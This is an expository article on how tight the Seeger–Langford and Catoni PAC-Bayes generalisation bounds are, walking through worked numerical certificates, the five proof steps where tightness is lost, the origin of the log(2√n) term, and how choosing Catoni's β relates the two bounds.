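# How Tight Are the Seeger–Langford and Catoni PAC-Bayes Bounds?

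## What do the two bounds say, and what would it mean for them to be tight?

PAC-Bayes bounds are upper limits on the error that a machine-learned predictor will make on new data, and anyone with the training data can compute them. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's term for a guarantee that holds with high probability and up to a small error. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions in the bounds, whose names, "prior" and "posterior", come from Bayesian statistics. The first PAC-Bayes bounds date from the late 1990s, and there are now dozens. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, single out the Seeger–Langford and Catoni bounds as two that people often use when they want a numerical value.

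### The setting

A learner has n examples, each an input with its correct answer. The theory assumes that they come independently from one unknown distribution, and that future examples will come from it too. Langford points out in his thesis, *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, that this is the only assumption a user has to take on trust, and that the user can check every other quantity in the bound when using it.

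A hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs to answers. A loss function scores each prediction between 0 (right) and 1 (as wrong as possible). The most common is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The population risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss on a new example from the data distribution, and it cannot be observed directly. The empirical risk is the hypothesis's average loss on the n training examples. Under the 0–1 loss, the population risk is the true error rate and the empirical risk is the training error.

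If a hypothesis is fixed before the data arrive, its empirical risk is a fair estimate of its population risk. But a learner picks a hypothesis because it did well on the data, so its empirical risk tends to be too low. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts with the simplest correction, a union bound, which adds up the chances that each candidate looks misleadingly good. If the best of 100 candidate classifiers errs on 26% of 1,000 examples, this limits its population risk to 0.322 with probability 95%. The extra 0.062 grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the method fails for a neural network with continuous weights, which has infinitely many.

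PAC-Bayes bounds replace the number of candidate hypotheses with two distributions over hypotheses. The user fixes the prior P without the data used in the bound, and chooses the posterior Q after seeing that data. Q can be any distribution and need not come from Bayes' rule. The bounds loosen as Q moves away from P, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q||P). This is the average of log(Q(h)/P(h)) over hypotheses h drawn from Q, with densities in place of probabilities in the continuous case. Logarithms are natural throughout, so the divergence is in nats. If Q equals P, the divergence is zero. If P spreads its weight evenly over M hypotheses and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is log M, the same term that comes from counting candidates. A divergence of 20 nats corresponds to putting all of Q's weight on a single hypothesis to which the prior gave a probability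 of about two in a billion.

The guarantees concern a predictor that draws a fresh hypothesis from Q for each prediction. Its risk, averaged over that draw, is the Gibbs risk, written R(Q) for the population and r(Q) for the empirical version. Most deployed systems are not random in this way. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) compute bounds for language models that rate the safety of other models' output, and they avoid the randomness by letting Q put all its weight on one model. The divergence is then finite only if the prior gives that model a positive probability, which a continuous prior does not, so they round the trained parameters to a finite code.

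An unlucky sample can mislead any method, so each of the two bounds has a failure probability, which is at most δ over the draw of the sample. With δ = 0.05, the 95% describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data, not the probability that the bound holds for one finished predictor. The bound's value for that predictor, stated together with δ, is the predictor's certificate. Alquier gives the example of a risk of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99.

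### The Seeger–Langford bound

With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the following holds for every posterior Q at once:

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q||P) + log(2√n/δ)] / n

The bound holds for every posterior Q at once, so a learner can search through any number of posteriors, or even minimise the bound itself, and the guarantee still covers the one it chooses.

The small kl on the left is the same divergence as the large one, taken between two coin flips with success probabilities q and p:

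kl(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

kl(q, p) is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away on either side. The bound therefore limits how far the population risk can lie from the empirical risk, as measured by kl. To get a certificate, which is an upper bound on the population risk itself, one finds the largest p for which kl(r(Q), p) is at most the right-hand side. This step is called kl inversion. It has no closed formula, but kl is convex in p, so a binary search quickly finds the answer to any desired accuracy.

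With n = 1,000 examples, an empirical Gibbs risk of 0.10, a divergence of 20 and δ = 0.05, the numerator on the right is the sum of 20 for the divergence, 3.00 for log(1/δ) and 4.15 for log(2√n), or about 27.14. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0271. The bound allows a population risk of 0.18, because kl(0.10, 0.18) is 0.0250, but rules out 0.19, because kl(0.10, 0.19) is 0.0306. The two sides are equal at 0.184, so the bound guarantees a population Gibbs risk of at most 0.184, with failure probability 5%.

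There is also a crossing on the other side, at 0.044. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, a 2025 reinforcement learning paper, defines both an upper and a lower inverse of kl, and 0.044 is the lower one. Given the data, the inequality allows any population risk between 0.044 and 0.184, so 0.184 is an upper bound on the error rather than an estimate of it.

kl is harder to read than the plain difference R(Q) − r(Q), but it accounts for how much an average of coin flips fluctuates, which is little when the coin nearly always lands the same way. With the right-hand side fixed at 0.0271, an empirical risk of 0.50 gives a certificate of 0.615, a margin of 0.115. The margin falls to 0.084 at an empirical risk of 0.10 and to 0.027 at zero. Bounds on the plain difference keep the full margin at every empirical risk, so they are loosest for accurate predictors, which are the ones people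 most want to certify.

### The Catoni bound

Fix a number β above 0 before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once:

R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−β·r(Q) − (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−β))

The population risk now stands alone on the left, so there is nothing to invert, and the log(2√n) term is gone. But the user has to choose β, and each value gives a different bound.

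Inside the exponential, β multiplies the empirical risk but not the divergence. Dividing by 1 − e^(−β), which is close to β when β is small, then scales up the whole expression. A small β therefore inflates the complexity term, while a large one inflates the training error. With the example's inputs, the bound is 0.341 at β = 0.1, 0.183 at β = 1 and 0.410 at β = 5. A user who had fixed β = 1 in advance would get a bound slightly below the Seeger–Langford value, but fixing β = 5 would give one more than twice as high from the same predictor and data.

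The user also can't try all three values of β and report the smallest bound without changing δ, because β would then depend on the data, and the proof covers only a β chosen independently of the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a version that holds for all β simultaneously. This version brings back a logarithmic term in n and is equivalent to the Seeger–Langford bound.

A fixed β has one practical attraction. As Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note, the posterior that minimises the Catoni bound has an explicit form: multiply the prior weight of each hypothesis by exp(−nβ × its empirical risk) and rescale so that the weights sum to one. The Seeger–Langford bound is not convex in Q, which makes it harder to minimise. (Readers who go to the papers should watch the letters. Both Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues write λ for nβ, and use β for the failure probability.)

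### Who proved what

David McAllester gave the first bounds of this form in 1998 and 1999. They limit the difference between the two risks to roughly the square root of KL(Q||P)/(2n) plus smaller terms. In a 2001 technical report, John Langford and Matthias Seeger replaced the difference with kl. Their right-hand side, reproduced in Langford's thesis, was [KL(Q||P) + log(2n/δ)]/(n − 1). Their conference paper with Nimrod Megiddo, *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, comes from the same work and covers predictors that vote. Seeger's *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2002) then gave a much simpler proof of McAllester's theorem using convex duality.

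*A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2004) introduced the modern constant by replacing 2n with 2√n and n − 1 with n. Maurer's proof covers any loss between 0 and 1, whereas the early papers treated only the 0–1 loss. It needs at least 8 examples, but Germain and colleagues later checked the smaller cases numerically. Maurer called the improvement "not spectacular, but significant". In the running example, it lowers the certificate from 0.190 to 0.184. Olivier Catoni published his bound in a 2007 monograph.

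### A yardstick from held-out data

There is a much older way to certify a predictor, which is to keep some examples away from training and count the errors on them. Nothing about the predictor then depends on those examples, so neither a prior nor a divergence comes into it. For n_test held-out examples the Chernoff bound, as Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, state it, is

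kl(test error, population risk) ≤ log(1/δ) / n_test

with probability at least 1 − δ. Inverting kl as before turns it into an upper limit on the risk. A test error of 0.10 on 1,000 held-out examples, with δ = 0.05, gives 0.125. (For the 0–1 loss an exact calculation with the binomial distribution does slightly better still.)

The comparison with 0.184 is not yet fair, because the held-out figure uses 1,000 examples that were not used in training, but it does show where the PAC-Bayes number comes from. When Q equals P, the divergence is zero and the Seeger–Langford bound has the same form as the Chernoff bound except for the extra log(2√n). Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the direct argument that avoids this term for a single fixed predictor does not combine with the PAC-Bayes analysis. Still, most of the gap between 0.125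 and 0.184 comes from the 20 nats of divergence.

### Four meanings of "tight"

In its plainest sense, "tight" means that the certificate lies close to the population risk. If the predictor in the example really errs 11% of the time, a certificate of 0.184 is about 7 points too high, and whether that counts as tight depends on what the certificate is for. Nobody can observe the population risk, so researchers subtract the error on a separate test set from the certificate instead. Lamb and colleagues (2026) use "tight" in this sense when they report this difference for their safety judges. Seeger's 2002 Edinburgh report, an earlier version of the article on Gaussian processes, already claimed that the bounds "can be very tight" on a real task at moderate sample sizes. Langford's project page, *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, describes a dedication to bounds so tight that a computer could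 conceivably use them directly.

Vacuous bounds, which are no better than the trivial limit, are at the other end of this scale. Alquier gives the example of a small network with 100 hidden units and weights of plus or minus one that classifies 10,000 images without a mistake. For this network, the simple bound for finite sets gives a limit on the error rate that is well above 1. Getting a bound below 1 is an achievement for a neural network, but a much weaker one than getting close to the true error rate. For example, a bound of 0.6 for a predictor that errs 3% of the time is not vacuous, but few people would call it tight.

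A commenter on *The State of Tight Bounds*, a post on the learning-theory blog hunch.net, objected that this test would have ruled out many bounds that gave useful guidance in designing algorithms, including some that are always above 1. The objection seems right for design, because a bound can rank two predictors correctly while overstating the error of both. It doesn't apply to a bound used as a certificate, because a certificate is used for its numerical value.

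Much of the theoretical literature instead calls one formula "tighter" than another if it returns a smaller value for the same empirical risk, divergence, n and δ. On the running inputs, the square-root bound with Maurer's constant gives 0.216 and kl inversion gives 0.184, so the Seeger–Langford bound is the tighter of the two. This comparison requires no predictor or data, and even the tightest formula can be far above the error it bounds. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses the word in this sense when it calls the Seeger–Langford bound one of the tightest known of its kind. So does *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), which derives an approximation to the kl inverse that is "universally tighter" than an earlier one, though both approximations are at least as large as the exact inverse.

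The Seeger–Langford and Catoni bounds both follow from one general theorem, in which the user chooses the convex function that compares empirical with population risk. Foong and colleagues asked for the smallest value that any choice of function could produce. A bound that reaches this value is tight in the sense that nobody can improve it without a new idea or a further assumption. Their result is about this method of proof, and it takes the divergence as given.

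That last condition is easy to overlook. If the divergence in the running example rises from 20 to 2,000 nats and nothing else changes, the Seeger–Langford certificate goes from 0.184 to 0.92. No other comparison function would lower it noticeably, so the bound is about as tight as the proof allows, but it is useless as a certificate for a predictor that errs on a tenth of its training examples.

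Yet people cite the result about proofs as if it showed how close the certificates come to the true risk. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues write that both bounds are "known to be very tight", citing Foong and colleagues, and mention their use for numerical certificates in the same sentence. Elsewhere in the paper, they more carefully call the two bounds among the tightest in their setting, which is a comparison between formulas. Foong and colleagues do compare some bounds with the actual risk, but only on artificial one-dimensional problems with 30 to 60 examples. Their paper gives no evidence about how far a certificate for a large neural network lies above that network's error.

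The last way to judge tightness is to compare a PAC-Bayes bound with the one that held-out data would have given. The test set bound is the natural comparison because Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommended that people who report classification results switch to using it routinely. For a fair comparison, both methods should get the same total number of examples. The PAC-Bayes method trains on all of them, but its bound includes a penalty for the divergence. The test set method holds some out, which may well produce a worse predictor, but its bound includes almost no penalty. Which bound is lower depends on how much the held-out examples would have improved the predictor, and that can be a great deal when there are only a few dozen examples in total.

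## Where do the proofs lose tightness?

The Seeger–Langford and Catoni bounds share one proof, a chain of five inequalities. Whenever one of these inequalities is strict for the predictor in question, the certificate is higher than necessary. A better argument might recover some of these losses, but others depend on quantities that nobody can observe.

Germain and colleagues proved a first version of the general theorem in 2009. Bégin and colleagues added the last of the five steps in 2016, which makes the bound computable without knowledge of the data distribution. The user picks a comparator function Δ(q, p), which can be any convex function of an empirical risk q and a population risk p. For a loss between 0 and 1, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every posterior Q at once:

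Δ(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q||P) + log(I_Δ(n)/δ)] / n

The constant I_Δ(n) depends only on the comparator and the number of examples:

I_Δ(n) = sup over p in [0, 1] of Σ_{k=0}^{n} C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) exp(n·Δ(k/n, p))

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. The sum is the expected value of exp(nΔ) when a coin with success probability p is flipped n times, and the supremum is taken over all p. Setting Δ = kl gives the Seeger–Langford bound, because I_kl(n) is at most 2√n. Catoni's bound uses a different comparator, for which the constant is exactly 1. Foong and colleagues give the proof in an appendix, and it goes as follows.

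### Averaging over the posterior

Write r(h) and R(h) for the empirical and population risk of a single hypothesis h, so that r(Q) and R(Q) are their averages over Q. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so

n·Δ(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ E_Q[n·Δ(r(h), R(h))]

where E_Q is the average over hypotheses drawn from Q. The two sides are equal if all the hypotheses under Q have the same pair of risks. If they differ, the loss can be large. Suppose half of Q's weight is on hypotheses with a training error of 0 and a population risk of 0.05, and the other half on hypotheses with 0.20 and 0.25. The kl between the averages, 0.10 and 0.15, is 0.011. But the average of the two separate kl values is 0.029, and that larger number is the one the rest of the proof controls.

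Little tightness should be lost here if the posterior stays close to one trained network, because its hypotheses make mostly the same mistakes. Catoni's comparator is linear in the empirical risk, so only a spread in the population risks loosens his bound at this step.

### From the posterior to the prior

Q depends on the data in a way the theorem leaves open, which makes an average over Q hard to control. The second step replaces it with an average over the prior. For any function φ of the hypothesis,

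E_Q[φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q||P) + log E_P[exp(φ(h))]

This is the change-of-measure inequality, and it is where the divergence enters the bound. Alquier's proof also gives the exact amount lost. Multiply the prior weight of each hypothesis by exp(φ(h)), rescale so that the weights sum to one, and call the result P_φ. Writing out the definition of the divergence gives

KL(Q||P_φ) = KL(Q||P) + log E_P[exp(φ(h))] − E_Q[φ(h)]

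The right-hand side is the gap between the two sides of the inequality, so this step loses KL(Q||P_φ) nats. A KL divergence is never negative, which proves the inequality, and it is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the step is exact only for Q = P_φ.

In the theorem, φ(h) is n·Δ(r(h), R(h)). With Δ = kl, the posterior that loses nothing weights each hypothesis by exp(n·kl(r(h), R(h))), so it favours the hypotheses whose training error is most misleading about their population risk, in either direction. This posterior can't be computed, because R(h) is unknown, and nobody would want to deploy it. A learner favours hypotheses with low training error, some of which are misleading but many of which are good. Practical posteriors therefore lose some tightness at this step, and the loss can't be calculated from the data.

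There is also evidence that the divergence itself is the wrong penalty. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) replaces it with another measure of distance and shows that the result is a strict improvement. For large n, the new bound on the difference between the two risks has the order of

√[(KL(Q||P) × TV(Q, P) + log(√n/δ)) / n]

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P assign to the same event. It never exceeds 1, so the product is at most the divergence, and it is much smaller when Q is close to P. The gain is small at the divergence of the running example. If Q is a shifted copy of a Gaussian prior P and the divergence is 20 nats, the total variation distance is 0.998. The logarithm of n also remains in the bound.

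These first two steps involve no probability. They hold for every sample and every Q, which is why the final bound covers all posteriors at once.

### Markov's inequality

The only random quantity left is

W = E_P[exp(n·Δ(r(h), R(h)))]

which varies with the sample but no longer contains Q. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity exceeds its mean divided by δ with probability at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, log W is at most log(E_S[W]/δ), where E_S is the average over samples.

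Markov's inequality holds with equality only if W is zero with probability 1 − δ and equals its mean divided by δ otherwise. With kl, W is never below 1 because kl is never negative, so equality is impossible. Maurer called Markov's inequality "the loosest step in the proof", and a simple case supports this.

For a single hypothesis with a population risk of 0.10 under the 0–1 loss and 1,000 examples, W is exp(1,000·kl(r, 0.10)), where r is the training error. Its median over samples is about 1.2, but its mean is about 40 because W is enormous on samples that practically never occur. A sample with 500 errors has a probability below 10^(−220) but contributes 0.025 to the mean, compared with 0.042 from the most likely outcome, 100 errors.

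For a hypothesis fixed in advance, we can calculate how much tightness this loses. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* points out that the proof of the Chernoff bound, which covers this case, does not go through the mean of W. The Seeger–Langford bound with Q = P is the Chernoff bound with δ/(2√n) in place of δ, so its upper limit fails with probability at most δ/(2√n). For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 0.0008. A user who accepts a 5% chance of failure therefore gets a chance below 0.1%, but also a higher certificate. There is no equally simple calculation for a posterior chosen after seeing the data, so the loss in that case is unknown.

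Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, show another way in which this step is loose. They replace Markov's inequality, which covers only one moment, with Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that certain random processes ever cross a given level. For bounds built on convex comparators such as kl, this gives a version that is valid at every sample size from a preset n upwards and is just as tight as the original. Covering all sample sizes from the first example on loosens the bound by at most a constant factor and an iterated logarithm, log log n. The failure probability that users have been allowing for one sample size is therefore enough for infinitely many. This helps people who keep collecting data and want to stop when the bound looks good, but it does not lower the bound for a fixed data set.

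### Coin flips in place of losses

What remains is to limit the mean of W. The prior does not depend on the sample, so one can swap the two averages and take the average over samples first, for one fixed hypothesis at a time. (A prior chosen with the same data would break the proof here.) The task is now to bound

E_S[exp(n·Δ(r(h), R(h)))]

for a single h. Its losses on the n examples are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R(h), but their distribution is otherwise unknown. Maurer's Lemma 3 removes this difficulty by replacing each loss with a coin flip that has the same mean.

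With one example the argument is short. A loss of 0.3 lies three tenths of the way from 0 to 1, so the value of a convex function there is at most 0.7 times its value at 0 plus 0.3 times its value at 1. That is the function's average over a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.3. With n examples, Maurer does the same for each coordinate, using n independent coins. After averaging over the sample as well, every coin lands 1 with probability R(h). Since exp(nΔ) is a convex function of the losses, its mean over samples is at most its mean over coin flips:

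E_S[exp(n·Δ(r(h), R(h)))] ≤ Σ_{k=0}^{n} C(n, k) R(h)^k (1 − R(h))^(n−k) exp(n·Δ(k/n, R(h)))

Under the 0–1 loss, every loss is a coin flip and the two sides are equal. For other losses the step can loosen the bound, because a coin flip has the largest variance of any variable between 0 and 1 with a given mean. Seldin's textbook gives the extreme example of a loss that always equals 1/2. The training average then equals the population risk in every sample, so exp(n·kl) is always 1, but the proof replaces the losses with coin flips, for which the mean of exp(n·kl) is about 40 at n = 1,000. With the complexity term of the running example, the certificate for this predictor is 0.615, although its population risk is 0.5.

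Replacing the loss with a coin flip also loses tightness in less extreme cases. A loss that stays between 0.05 and 0.15 with a mean of 0.10 has a variance of at most 0.0025, while a coin flip with the same mean has a variance of 0.09. The Seeger–Langford bound cannot use this factor of 36 because it depends only on the average loss. Other PAC-Bayes bounds do use the variance. The replacement loses no tightness for error rates, which most published certificates concern.

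### The unknown risk

The sum above still contains R(h), which is unknown and differs between hypotheses. The last step replaces R(h) with the value p that makes the sum largest, which gives I_Δ(n) and completes the proof.

With kl the replacement costs nothing, because the unknown risk cancels. Writing out the exponential gives

exp(n·kl(k/n, p)) = (k/(np))^k × ((1 − k/n)/(1 − p))^(n−k)

and multiplying by p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) removes p altogether:

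I_kl(n) = Σ_{k=0}^{n} C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k)

The mean of exp(n·kl) is therefore the same for every coin, except that it is 1 for coins that always land the same way.

Other comparators do lose tightness at this step, and a one-sided version of kl is an example. A certificate only needs to guard against a population risk above the empirical one, but kl also grows when the population risk is below it. Foong and colleagues show that replacing any comparator with a version that never decreases in p never loosens the bound. For kl, the new version is zero wherever p is below q. At n = 1,000 and p = 0.10, this lowers the mean of the exponential from about 40 to about 9, which would save 1.5 nats. But the mean climbs back to 40 as p approaches 1, and the bound uses the supremum over p, so the constant doesn't change.

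### Where the √n comes from

Each term of I_kl(n) is the probability of exactly k successes in n flips of a coin whose success probability is k/n. A probability is at most 1 and there are n + 1 terms, so I_kl(n) is at most n + 1. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015) note in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* that earlier versions of the bound had this n + 1 in the logarithm.

The estimate is crude because even the most likely number of successes is not very likely when n is large. Stirling's formula for factorials shows that a term with k strictly between 0 and n is about 1/√(2πk(1 − k/n)), which is 0.025 at n = 1,000 and k = 500. Maurer added up the terms and found that the sum is at most exp(1/(12n))·√(πn/2) + 2, which he rounded up to 2√n. He also proved a lower estimate of √n for coin flips, so a sharper calculation of the same sum could improve 2√n only by a constant factor.

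| n | Lower estimate √n | Exact I_kl(n) | Maurer's finer estimate | 2√n | n + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 11.0 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 63.2 | 1,001 |

The constant enters the bound only through its logarithm, which is divided by n. Using the exact value in place of 2√n reduces that logarithm by 0.45 nats at n = 1,000, which lowers the certificate in the running example from 0.1839 to 0.1831. At n = 30 the reduction is 0.37 nats, but dividing by a smaller n makes its effect larger. With an empirical risk of 0.10, a divergence of 1 nat and δ = 0.05, the certificate falls from 0.389 to 0.379. Germain and colleagues state the bound with the exact sum, which a few lines of code can evaluate, so there is little reason to use 2√n on a small data set.

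Removing the constant altogether would have a larger effect, lowering the first certificate to 0.176 and the second to 0.317, if the resulting bounds were valid.

### Does every valid bound need the term?

Maurer asked whether one could eliminate the √n and looked for a case in which the proof really needs it. He took the posterior that makes change of measure exact, the one proportional to P(h)·exp(n·kl(r(h), R(h))). For 0–1 losses, the mean over samples of

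exp(E_Q[n·kl(r(h), R(h))] − KL(Q||P))

is then at least √n. Everything after Jensen's inequality and before Markov's is therefore as tight as it can be, at least for this one posterior. Maurer concluded that a proof without the term, if one exists, would need "a completely different path".

This result concerns the mean of an exponential, whereas a certificate needs kl to be rarely large. The mean can be large even when the typical value is small, as with the single hypothesis whose median is 1.2 and whose mean is 40. A lower limit on the mean therefore rules out proving the bound without the √n through the mean, but it doesn't give a sample, prior and posterior for which that bound fails more often than δ.

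There are also valid bounds that lack the term. One covers a countable set of hypotheses and a predictor that uses just one of them. Allow each hypothesis h a failure probability of P(h)·δ, apply the Chernoff bound to each, and add up the failures. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

kl(r(h), R(h)) ≤ [log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)] / n

as an upper limit on R(h). Langford's thesis contains this bound, under the name of the Occam bound. Foong and colleagues compare it with the Seeger–Langford bound for a posterior that puts all its weight on h, whose divergence is exactly log(1/P(h)). The two agree except that the PAC-Bayes bound has the additional log(2√n). For these posteriors, then, the term comes entirely from the method of proof.

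The term also disappears if the bound is only about averages. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (Hellström and Guedj, 2023) averages both risks and the divergence over all possible samples. The kl between the two average risks is then at most the average divergence divided by n, with no logarithm and no δ. The proof has no Markov step. The average empirical risk is also a fixed number, so the best Catoni parameter β does not vary with the sample. Such a bound cannot certify one trained predictor, but it shows that a kl bound can hold without the √n.

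The logarithm of n can also be reduced while keeping the guarantee for individual samples. Maurer mentions bounds by Catoni and others that shrink it to log log n or eliminate it, but multiply KL(Q||P) by a constant above 1. This works because the n in the exponent of the general theorem can be any positive number, as Germain and colleagues point out. With 0.9n, the mean of the exponential stays below a fixed limit however large n becomes, but the bound divides the divergence by 0.9n instead of n. This increases the contribution of a 20-nat divergence by about 2.2 nats, less than the 4.15 nats that log(2√n) adds at n = 1,000. For a divergence of 2,000 nats, the increase is 222 nats. Maurer considered the trade generally bad because the divergence grows faster than log n in most applications.

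Hellström and Guedj also have a bound for individual samples that leaves the divergence alone. They start from Catoni's bounds instead of the mean of exp(n·kl), and arrive at the Seeger–Langford bound with 2√n replaced by

(π²/3) × (1 + min{n·r(Q), KL(Q||P)})²

The sample size now matters only through n·r(Q), the expected number of training errors. If the posterior makes no training errors, the expression is 3.29 and its logarithm is 1.19 at every n. With 1,000 examples, a divergence of 20 nats and δ = 0.05, this lowers the certificate from 0.027 to 0.024. But at n = 1,000, the new expression is smaller than 2√n only if the expected number of errors or the divergence is below about 3.4. The running example has 100 errors and a divergence of 20 nats, so the logarithm is 7.28, compared with 4.15 for 2√n.

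For predictors with more than a handful of training errors and more than a few nats of divergence, there has been no progress since Maurer on whether the logarithmic term can shrink to a constant. Hellström and Guedj list the general question as open and add that the answer matters mainly for small data sets.

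## Are they really two different bounds?

The two bounds are closely related. The Catoni bound has a parameter β, and the Seeger–Langford bound has no parameter. The smallest value of the Catoni bound over all β > 0 is exactly the Seeger–Langford bound without its log(2√n) term. An early form of this result is Proposition 2.1 of *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2009). Foong and colleagues split the argument into four short lemmas, E.1 to E.4, and treat the boundary cases more carefully.

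### The Catoni comparator

The Catoni bound comes from the general theorem with the comparator

C_β(q, p) = −log(1 + p(e^(−β) − 1)) − βq

The expression inside the logarithm equals (1 − p) + p·e^(−β), which is the average of e^(−βX) when X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The comparator is linear in q and convex in p, so the general theorem applies to it.

Lemma E.3 states that the constant I_Δ(n) is exactly 1 for every C_β. To see why, flip the coin n times and let k be the number of successes. Then

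exp(n·C_β(k/n, p)) = e^(−βk) / (1 − p + p·e^(−β))^n

The flips are independent, so the mean of e^(−βk) is a product of n equal factors, (1 − p + p·e^(−β))^n. This cancels the denominator, so the mean of the whole expression is 1 for every p. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the bound has no term in n beyond the division by n. Germain and colleagues derive the comparator by starting from F(p) − βq with F unspecified and choosing the F that makes the mean equal to 1.

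Write α for [KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ)]/n, which is 0.0230 in the running example. The theorem now gives C_β(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ α, and taking exponentials turns this into

1 − R(Q)(1 − e^(−β)) ≥ exp(−β·r(Q) − α)

Solving for R(Q) gives the Catoni bound.

### How the comparators fit together

Lemma E.1 states that the largest value of C_β(q, p) over all real β, positive or negative, is kl(q, p). For q and p strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative with respect to β is

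p·e^(−β) / (1 − p + p·e^(−β)) − q

The fraction falls steadily from 1 to 0 as β increases, so the derivative is zero at exactly one β, and C_β has its maximum there. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(−β) = q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)), or

β = log[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

With this β, the expression inside the logarithm of the comparator becomes (1 − p)/(1 − q). Substituting both gives

log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) − q·log(p/q) − q·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

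which rearranges to kl(q, p).

The best β is the log-odds of p minus the log-odds of q. When p is above q, the case that matters for an upper bound, the best β is positive, and by Lemma E.2 it is the only positive β that attains the maximum. When p is below q, the best β is negative. Then 1 − e^(−β) is also negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality and gives a lower limit on the risk, like the 0.044 in the running example.

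For a fixed p, the graph of kl(q, p) against q is a U-shaped curve that touches zero at q = p. The graph of C_β is a straight line with slope −β that touches this curve from below. At p = 0.176, the line for β = 0.655 touches it at q = 0.10 and the line for β = 1 at q = 0.073. The kl comparator therefore equals the largest of the Catoni comparators at each q. Hellström and Guedj extend this construction to losses that don't behave like coin flips by using other bounding distributions, and show that taking the maximum over the corresponding family gives the tightest bound.

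### The best β

Let q = r(Q), and let p* be the largest p for which kl(q, p) is at most α. Assume q > 0 and p* < 1. This is the Seeger–Langford calculation without the log(2√n) term. Since C_β is never larger than kl, C_β(q, p*) is at most α for every β, so no Catoni bound is lower than p*. For the β given by Lemma E.2 with p = p*, C_β(q, p*) equals kl(q, p*), which is α. C_β(q, p) increases with p when β is positive, so the Catoni bound for this β is p*.

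In the running example, p* is 0.176 and the best β is 0.655. Other values of β give higher bounds:

| β | Catoni bound |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.179 |
| 0.655 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.231 |

The Seeger–Langford bound is 0.184, so the Catoni bound is lower for any β between about 0.42 and 1.02. Germain and colleagues stated that, in general, the Seeger–Langford bound without its logarithmic term is never above a Catoni bound, but with the term there are always some values of β for which the Catoni bound is lower. Foong and colleagues proved that, for fixed data, no other comparator gives a lower value than the best Catoni bound.

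One can also estimate the best β without inverting kl. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, derives the approximation

β ≈ √(2α / (q(1 − q)))

which gives 0.715 in the running example. The bound there is 0.1765, compared with 0.1762 at the true optimum, so small errors in β hardly matter. Catoni's own example has n = 1,000, an empirical risk of 0.2 and a divergence of 10, and uses a version of the bound for averages over samples, which has no δ. The approximate β gives a bound just under 0.2604, and the exact minimum is 0.2603.

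### Why the data cannot choose β

0.176 is not a valid certificate under the Catoni theorem. For each fixed β, the bound fails on at most a fraction δ of samples, but different values of β may fail on different samples. Someone who looks at the data and then picks the β with the lowest bound gets a wrong result whenever the bound for that β fails. The proof can limit the chance of this only by adding up δ for every candidate β, and with infinitely many candidates the total is infinite, so it gives no guarantee. Foong and colleagues call this way of choosing β "illegal".

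For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, choosing the best β after seeing the data is harmless. Each Catoni bound then fails when the training error falls below a threshold that depends on β. The bound with the highest threshold therefore fails whenever any of the others does, and it fails with probability at most δ. The result is the Chernoff bound for held-out data. With many hypotheses, the bound for β = 0.5 can fail on one sample through one posterior, while the bound for β = 2 fails on another sample through a different posterior. The probability that at least one bound fails can then be higher than for any single β. Foong and colleagues had neither a proof that it stays within δ nor a case in which it exceeds δ, so they call the minimised expression the conjectured kl bound.

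A user can still choose β from earlier data sets, or from examples set aside for building the prior.

### What a valid choice costs

A grid is the simplest way to let the data influence β. The user lists some values in advance, divides δ among them by a union bound, and reports the lowest resulting bound. Alquier analyses equal shares, for which log(1/δ) becomes log(m/δ) with m values. A grid of β = 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 adds log 5, or 1.61 nats, to the numerator. In the running example, the lowest of the five bounds is then 0.1827, at β = 0.5.

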